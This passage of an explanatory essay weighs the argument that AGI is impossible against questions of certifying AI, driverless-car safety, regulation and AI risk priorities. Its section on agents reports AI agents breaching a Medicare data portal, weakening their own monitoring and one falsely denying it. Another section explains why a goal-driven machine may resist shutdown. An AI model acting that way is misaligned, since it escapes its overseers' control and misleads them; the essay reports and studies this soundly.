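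Two parts of this reasoning are hard to apply to neural networks. Nobody knows how to establish the initial 95%, because engineers cannot inspect a large network for faults as they do conventional software. The forecast also assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones, an assumption Landgrebe and Smith reject for open environments.

Testing can show that a system meets less demanding requirements. In an illustrative analysis, Durand and colleagues allow an aircraft to report a wrong pitch angle only once in a billion approaches, but to miss the runway once in 10,000. The second limit is looser because the network doesn't control the aircraft, and conventional systems monitor its output. About 30,000 representative approaches without a miss would support that limit with 95% confidence, and engineers can do much of the testing in a simulator if they have checked it against real flights.

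Landgrebe's proposal to replace explanation with testing therefore works when an occasional failure is acceptable. When failures must be extremely rare, much of the confidence in a system has to come from understanding how at least some of its parts work.

### Guards made of simpler parts

Bloomfield and Rushby want that understanding to come from parts without any AI. In their dependability approach, engineers assume that a network will sometimes fail and surround it with simpler systems that can keep the failure from causing harm. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with trying to make the network itself trustworthy through careful training and testing, and accept that most real systems will need some of both.

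The clearest example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A network can fly the drone in any way inside the block, while a conventional navigation system tracks the drone's position and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone is about to leave. Engineers can certify both conventional systems by established methods, and the safety of people outside the block doesn't depend on the network.

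The drone's guard has an advantage over the electricity company's chatbot because it has its own source of information, whereas the chatbot's theorem prover relies on the network's output. The company could add a similar guard that looks up the customer's account before revoking a contract. If the customer has no recent contract to revoke, the network's interpretation of the request is probably wrong.

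A driverless car is much harder to guard, because the guard has to locate pedestrians, and engineers currently need machine learning to recognise them reliably. An automatic emergency brake with simple sensors can prevent some collisions, but it misses many other dangers and may brake sharply when it doesn't need to. A guard that detects more of these dangers needs its own neural network, which is as difficult to certify as the one driving the car.

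In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown, and never settled on a prediction of her path. Correct rules for avoiding people would not have been enough, because applying them requires predicting where a person is going.

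Engineers can also combine several different networks, in the hope that they won't all fail together. If two networks each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. But some scenes are hard for every network. If one case in 20,000 defeats both, the pair fails at least 5,000 times as often as it would if the failures were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby think diversity usually helps, but know of no feasible way to prove that failures are independent.

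### What driverless cars show

Waymo's cars do well on injury crashes when judged against human drivers rather than the proof-like standard in Landgrebe and Smith's book. Injury crashes are common enough that the 270 million driverless miles in Waymo's analysis allow an informative comparison.

Deaths are too rare for that. Americans suffer a little over ten road deaths per billion miles, so 270 million miles of average driving would lead to about three. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes less than one death per billion miles, a company would need three billion miles without one, or about eleven times the distance in Waymo's analysis. (The national average also includes many roads on which Waymo's cars don't drive.)

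People may reasonably want more than a modest improvement in safety. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who noted that Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year and thought that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. He may be right about how the public would react. But if those were the alternatives, rejecting the cars would result in about 2,900 more deaths a year, and so would demanding proof of safety for as long as nobody could provide it.

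An average can still hide a serious weakness. Cars that run the same software share its faults, so if one car mishandles an unusual situation, the whole fleet may too. Several of Waymo's cars drove into a construction closure before California barred the company's cars from freeways in November 2026. Waymo said that there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

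Both the crash figures and these failures matter when judging safety. California withdrew permission for the conditions in which the evidence had become weak. To do that, the state needed reports of what had gone wrong and the authority to act on them, but not a model of every possible road closure. This kind of supervision catches some faults only after they have put people at risk, so it suits machines whose worst failures are local and limited, and is poorly suited to systems that could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

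### The rules at the end of 2026

Europe's main AI rules require neither a proof of safety nor a full explanation of a network. Among permitted systems, the European Union's AI Act sets the strictest requirements for those it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery. Providers will have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, document the system, allow for human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and security. The Act does not define "appropriate" as a specific failure rate.

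Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but these requirements have not. An amendment passed in 2026 postponed the rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 (European Parliament research service, *AI Act* timeline, 2025, updated October 2026).

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had finished one such standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the Act lets providers check their own compliance, so no outside body has to certify the system.

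The Commission acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. Landgrebe concludes that we should stop asking for explanations and certify systems by testing them, while the Commission sees a need for regulation, because a rejected job applicant may be unable to tell whether the decision was unfair. A certificate that the software is right 98% of the time doesn't help an applicant who suspects they are in the other 2%. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them. Testing can replace explanation as evidence of safety, but it can't explain a decision to the person affected.

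International standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and auditors can certify organisations against it. The certificate covers an organisation's procedures and does not establish that any particular model is safe. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) gives guidance on AI in road vehicles, including how to argue that a learned component is safe enough.

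Aviation has a stricter safety culture, but its rules for AI are also unfinished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s first proposal, published in November 2025, covers AI that assists people or works with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the public comment period had closed in March and that the agency had not yet answered the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

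In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels of AI, from Level 0, which processes information without a link to decisions, to Level 3, which may operate with little or no human intervention. The agency expects evidence that a system works throughout its declared conditions of use, that its data represent those conditions, and that someone will notice if its performance gets worse. Applicants must also show that the role they assign to people is realistic. EASA's draft guidance did not cover Level 3 until June 2026.

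The agency applies the logic behind a guard to software tools. If people or other systems fully and independently verify a tool's output, the tool may not need approval. If an airline relies on the output without such a check, the tool needs approval at a level that matches the risk.

Engineers are also waiting for a joint American and European standard on machine learning in aircraft, known as ED-324 or ARP6983. In slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing the standard, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE has since listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

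### Turning the argument around

The anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten draws a different lesson from Landgrebe and Smith's book. People build things they don't understand all the time, so complexity need not prevent them from building AI. But it may prevent alignment, which means making sure that an AI system acts as people intend. On this reading, intelligent systems will "forever defy attempts at formal safety guarantees".

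To build an AGI, engineers need one machine that copes about as well as people do, and people make mistakes. A safety guarantee has to cover every situation within its scope, including rare ones and those that an attacker chooses. A partial model of the world may therefore be good enough for building an AGI but useless for guaranteeing its safety. This makes the premise that nobody can adequately model a complex system more plausible when applied to safety guarantees than when applied to building an AGI.

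*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a design for provably safe AI with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system will meet the specification according to the world model, or at least calculates a bound on the risk that it won't. The proof might be very long, and an AI might write it, but a small, well-tested program could check it. Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative.

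This approach has the same weak point as the electricity company's chatbot. A theorem prover can guarantee only that a conclusion follows from its premises, which may not describe the world accurately. If the world model leaves out a way of harming people, a system can harm them in that way without violating the proof.

Still, "forever" is too strong, because a model can support a guarantee without predicting what will happen. Suppose that the guarded drone flies at a speed v of up to 20 metres per second, that its guard takes t = 0.5 seconds to react, and that its brakes slow it by at least a = 5 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is at most

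vt + v²/(2a) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

If the guard takes over whenever the drone comes within 50 metres of the boundary, the drone provably will not cross it. The proof covers every possible output of the network, however large the network is, and doesn't depend on knowing how the network makes decisions. It uses upper and lower limits instead of a forecast. The proof fails if a gust of wind makes the brakes less effective than the model assumes.

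Engineers can guarantee a property like this because they can describe it precisely and put limits on the few quantities that affect it. Nobody knows how to do the same for a requirement like "never cause serious harm to people". The specification would have to define harm, and the world model would have to cover how people respond to advice, persuasion and new technology. Landgrebe and Smith's arguments count strongly against a guarantee that broad, though they do not establish that AGI is impossible.

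The reviewer does not fully endorse the reversal either, and warns against stringing together too many propositions with varying degrees of evidence. The warning also applies to long safety proofs. If a proof depends on 50 independent assumptions in its world model, each 99% likely to be true, the probability that all of them hold is only about 61%.

Engineers can reduce this risk by checking assumptions while the system runs. A drone can carry a wind gauge and land when the wind exceeds the limit assumed in the safety proof. Nobody has a comparable instrument to detect when a model of human behaviour is no longer accurate enough.

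## How does the belief change which dangers a person works on?

Someone who is certain that nobody can build an AGI has no reason to work on keeping one under control. People who hold this belief, or one close to it, have reached very different conclusions about what to work on instead, and some people who reject it have similar priorities.

### One premise, several priorities

Landgrebe and Smith subtitled their book "Artificial Intelligence without Fear". In the foreword, they quote Elon Musk's warning that AI could become an immortal dictator, and answer "Relax." They add that if they are right, a significant part of the investment in AI may be "money down the drain". But they call themselves fervent optimists about narrow AI, meaning systems for limited tasks such as translation. Landgrebe's company sells such systems to businesses that process insurance claims and medical bills.

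Smith worries more about people than about machines. In an interview with Soldavini (2024), in *L'intelligenza artificiale non dominerà il mondo*, he accepted that unscrupulous people might use AI to gain power, though he thought this fear was exaggerated too. He also said it was not for him to decide whether a human should always make the final decision to use a lethal weapon. His premise doesn't settle that question, because a weapon can select the wrong target without being an AGI.

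Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, accepts Landgrebe and Smith's argument that AGI cannot be built, but not their reassurance. He recommends changing their book's title and deleting its subtitle and last page, where they write that the main challenge will be finding new work for people whose jobs machines take over, and that such work will appear as it has in the past. Fjelland thinks they overlook propaganda, surveillance and the loss of fulfilling jobs, none of which requires AGI.

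His main concern is the "degeneration effect", the loss of skills that people stop practising. He gives two examples. In 2009 the autopilot on an airliner approaching Buffalo switched off as the plane was about to stall. The captain pulled the controls back when he should have pushed them forward, and everyone on board died. In 1995 the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on satellite navigation after a fault in the antenna, sailed off course for more than a day and ran aground.

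These accidents are weak evidence that automation destroys skills. The captain had failed several flight tests, so he may never have fully mastered the skill. The ship's officers seem to have trusted their equipment too much, which is different from forgetting how to navigate.

Newer research supports Fjelland better. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examine patients' bowels for precancerous growths. After their clinics introduced an AI system that points out suspicious spots, the doctors found growths in 22.4% of patients when working without it, down from 28.4% before. The two groups of patients were different, so AI may not explain the whole drop.

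An experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gives clearer evidence of cause and effect. Nearly a thousand Turkish school students practised mathematics with or without a chatbot. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems, but scored 17% lower in an exam without it than students who had practised without a chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed this harm.

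Landgrebe and Smith agree that relying on AI can weaken skills such as map reading, but they leave the subject to sociologists and cultural critics. They suggest that most people merely exchange one repetitive habit for another, such as the rosary for the iPhone. This is a poor answer to the Polish study, because a patient can die from a missed growth.

Jaeger wants people to discuss the dangers and opportunities of current narrow AI, and to stop using the term "AI agent" because algorithms only act on someone's behalf. He considers AGI extremely unlikely within the present approach to AI, though he does not claim it is strictly impossible.

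Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and their colleagues, who consider human-like AI out of reach in practice, want cognitive scientists to go back to using AI as a theoretical tool to help explain how minds work. Van Rooij and Guest point out on a Radboud University page that people made tide tables long before they understood tides, and that nobody thinks the tables explain the tides.

They also want universities to resist the AI industry. *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, by Guest, Suarez and colleagues, compares the acceptance of AI companies' claims to the earlier acceptance of tobacco and oil industry thinking. An open letter, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), asks Dutch universities to reconsider their financial ties with AI companies. It also asks them to keep AI out of their own software and to ban it from student assignments,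 according to a signatory's blog post, *On the Uncritical Adoption of "AI" in Academia*.

Most of these demands don't depend on the group's disputed proof. If students lose skills by letting AI write their essays, a more capable AI would make the problem worse. Believing that AGI is impossible removes one danger from the list but doesn't determine how to rank the others. That ranking depends on further views about work, education and politics, and the sceptics disagree about these.

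### Similar priorities, different views

Some prominent critics of takeover scenarios do not claim that AGI is impossible. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to transform society as electricity did, but over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They think people can stay in control through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They regard a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI as speculative, and worry more about discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. Their main recommendation is resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose efforts to restrict powerful models to a few organisations, because they think this would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

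In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the pursuit of AGI itself, which they trace to a group of ideologies that they link to eugenics. They also argue that engineers cannot test whether a system is safe unless they know what it is for and the conditions in which people will use it, and that a system meant to do everything has no defined purpose or conditions of use. They therefore urge researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks.

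Landgrebe and Smith quote the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who in 2016 called predictions of a robot takeover "an unhelpful distraction". She worried more about software that is not smart enough to avoid damaging complex human institutions.

Different evidence bears on each of these views. Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can ever build an AGI, so a working one would refute them. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast how quickly AI will spread and who will control it, and their forecast could fail even if nobody ever builds an AGI. Gebru and Torres judge what engineers ought to build, and their judgement would matter most if AGI were possible.

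### Does seeking power take a will?

Landgrebe and Smith also have an argument against takeover that does not mention general intelligence:

- W1. Only something with a will can seek power.
- W2. No machine can have a will, because nobody can model a will mathematically.
- W3. So no machine can seek power.

Smith told Dormehl (2022), in *Why AI will never rule the world*, that a machine without a will cannot have an evil will, and that without an evil will "there's nothing to be afraid of". He allowed that people may fear machines the way they fear guns, because of the people who use them.

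W2 relies on the disputed claim that nobody can build what nobody can model. But even if W2 is true, Smith's conclusion does not follow. Smallpox has no will, yet it killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. Pursuing a goal doesn't require a will either. Jaeger, who strongly denies that machines are real agents, says that a bacterium pursues goals without any intention, and that algorithms can have purposes and some autonomy, although people supply them.

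Jonathan Simon's *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* replies to the argument about takeover. Simon writes that even if there are limits on how well a computer can cope with the world, a machine might still outperform people at many power-seeking tasks. It might fall short of human intelligence in many respects and still be better at making money, winning people over or breaking into computers. He compares this to people's power over chimpanzees. People can't predict the weather or the stock market well, but they still decide what happens to chimpanzees.

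Landgrebe and Smith answered that seeking power requires a will, which Simon had overlooked. They said that chimpanzees have a will but computers will never have one, even though computers can beat people at many tasks. The dispute is partly about the word "seeking". If seeking power includes wanting it, W1 is true by definition. But a system that collects money and access without wanting them could do the same damage.

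A system might do this because money, access and staying switched on help with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Suppose that a machine can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among n other outcomes. Suppose also that its goal ranks all n + 1 outcomes in a random order. The probability that its best outcome requires staying on is

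n / (n + 1)

With nine other outcomes, a machine that pursued its goal perfectly would stay on in 90% of cases, and with 99 it would stay on in 99%. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved more general results of this kind. The calculation doesn't assume that the machine has a will. It also doesn't predict what real systems will do, because developers don't choose goals at random and trained systems don't pursue any goal perfectly.

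These objections don't answer Landgrebe and Smith's other argument against takeover, that only an AGI could persuade people to give it the help it would need. But that is a claim about ability, so evidence can count against it. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side in 64% of the debates that weren't ties. Changing someone's mind in a short debate is far easier than recruiting people for a long and dangerous project, but the result shows that a machine can be persuasive without being an AGI.

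### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026. Most dated from May or June. In June an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

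Later in October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring meant to keep them safe. One of the agents then falsely denied it. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reported that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, but thought the agents might simply have been too persistent.

These agents did something people had not authorised, whether or not they have a will. The cases also show a weakness in Smith's comparison with guns. Laws that keep guns away from dangerous people can prevent shootings, but checking users' intentions would not have stopped the agents from misreading routine instructions. Smith can still say that people are responsible, since OpenAI built and ran the agents. But preventing such incidents requires limits on the agents as well as on the people who use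 them.

In a footnote to their October 2026 article, Landgrebe and Smith cite outages at Amazon in March 2026 as an example of the damage that AI-written code can do. Code can cause this kind of damage whether or not the AI that wrote it has a will.

None of these incidents comes close to a takeover. The 19 cases also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish and the count leaves out the tasks its agents completed without trouble. The incidents refute the claim that a machine without a will is nothing to be afraid of, but they don't show how bad the harm could get.

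### What expert surveys show

Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on AI safety. Their answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The clusters differed on how important AI safety is, but 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

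Field's results show that certain beliefs and priorities go together, but not which causes which. Learning about a risk may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about it. Colleagues may influence both. The sample is also small, and people with strong opinions may have been more willing to take part.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research in March 2025 that included a survey of 475 people. In the survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. If everyone answered both questions, at least 53% (76 + 77 − 100) held both views, so people can doubt that current methods lead to AGI and still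 care about risk. About 70% opposed halting AGI research until people can fully control such systems.

The largest of these surveys, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reached 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad, and about 70% wanted safety research to get more priority. A newer project, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has collected forecasts from 339 experts since 2025, mainly about how quickly AI will advance and what effects it will have.

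None of these surveys reports the priorities of people who accept Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion that AGI is strictly impossible. Someone who thinks AGI can never exist and someone who expects it in 300 years will usually give the same answer to a question about the next few decades. But their priorities may differ, since only the second has a reason to protect later generations from it.

There is better evidence on Vallor's worry about distraction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom read about AI as a threat to human existence. These readers became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments did not study parliaments or research funders, who may still have less attention to spare.

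### The costs of being wrong

If people wrongly believe that AGI is impossible, they may not prepare for it. They may also miss what less general systems can do. Landgrebe told Dormehl that when customers suggested he build chatbots, he replied that chatbots wouldn't work. The interview appeared in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. A company that makes this kind of mistake loses business but can change course, while a society that discovers too late that it was wrong about a catastrophe might not be able to.

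If people wrongly believe that AGI is possible, they may waste money and talent. In the same interview, Smith said that the American military's AI centre had given a contractor roughly $10 billion and got nothing for it. He seems to have been thinking of JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2021 after a legal dispute, having spent at most a small part of the money. There may be better examples, but it also matters what the money was for. Companies spend far more on building advanced AI than anyone spends on preventing catastrophes from it, and much of what they build is useful even if it never leads to AGI.

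People can also neglect present harms. Research on a larger danger doesn't help someone who loses a job or is refused a loan today because of a faulty system. Measures against an imaginary danger can also do harm. For example, if governments let only a few companies build powerful models, those companies gain power whether or not AGI is possible.

A simple calculation shows how these costs compare. Suppose that a donor has $1 billion and gives AGI a probability q of being possible. Suppose also that an AGI, if possible, has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that the donation would reduce this to 9.9%. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

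q × 0.001 × 8,000,000,000

If the donor is 95% sure that AGI is impossible, q is 0.05 and the answer is 400,000. A charity that saves a life for every $5,000, roughly what the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates for its top recommendations, would save 200,000 with the same money if it could keep up that rate. The two are equal when q is 0.025, so on these numbers the donor should prefer the charity only if they are more than 97.5% sure that AGI is impossible.

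It is hard to be that sure on the basis of the Landgrebe–Smith argument alone. It has five premises, and someone who gives each a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, should give all five together only 59%. To reach 97.5%, they would need to be about 99.5% sure of each. (They might have other reasons to believe the conclusion.)

The least reliable number in the calculation is the reduction from 10% to 9.9%, because nobody knows how to measure what a donation does to the risk of extinction. If the effect were a tenth as large, the donor should prefer the charity unless AGI had at least a 25% chance of being possible. A person who thinks AGI is fairly likely might therefore reasonably work on malaria or biased software if they see no promising way to make AGI safer. The calculation also counts only one kind of catastrophe. Even if AGI is impossible, someone could use a narrow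 system to help design a dangerous virus.

### Measures that make sense either way

Simon ended his review of Landgrebe and Smith's book with the words "I am still afraid". He nevertheless thinks that even people who reject their argument can learn from it. In his later essay he wrote that understanding the limits of AI may help with problems ranging from bias in current models to rogue AI. Several practical measures would be useful on either view:

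| Measure | Reason if AGI is impossible | Reason if AGI is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt public reports of incidents with AI agents | Other companies can avoid the same faults | People get early warning of a loss of control |
| Narrow permissions for agents, and records of what they do | Ordinary mistakes do less damage | A much more capable system can reach less |
| Tests by outside experts | Buyers learn which claims are exaggerated | Governments learn about dangerous abilities |
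| Regular practice without AI for doctors, pilots and students | People keep their skills | People can still check a system's work or take over from it |
| Checks on orders for synthetic DNA | It is harder to misuse narrow AI to make a virus | An AGI has one less way to cause a catastrophe |

People on the two sides would still disagree about how much to spend on each danger. Someone who expects only narrow AI might be satisfied with tests for common faults, while someone who expects an AGI would also want tests for deliberate deception.

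People who believe AGI is impossible and people who believe it is possible would disagree about the value of research on controlling machines that outperform people at everything. This research may be the most important work of all if AGI is possible, but otherwise it is useful only for what it teaches about present systems.

Whether people believe AGI is possible predicts less reliably whether they would support a ban on building it. If AGI is impossible, a ban would prevent nothing useful, so Landgrebe and Smith's premise gives no direct reason to oppose one. Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop trying to build AGI, and so do some of the people who most fear that researchers will succeed. But enforcing a ban would require a definition of AGI, and a loose one could also prohibit the narrow systems that Landgrebe and Smith want more of.
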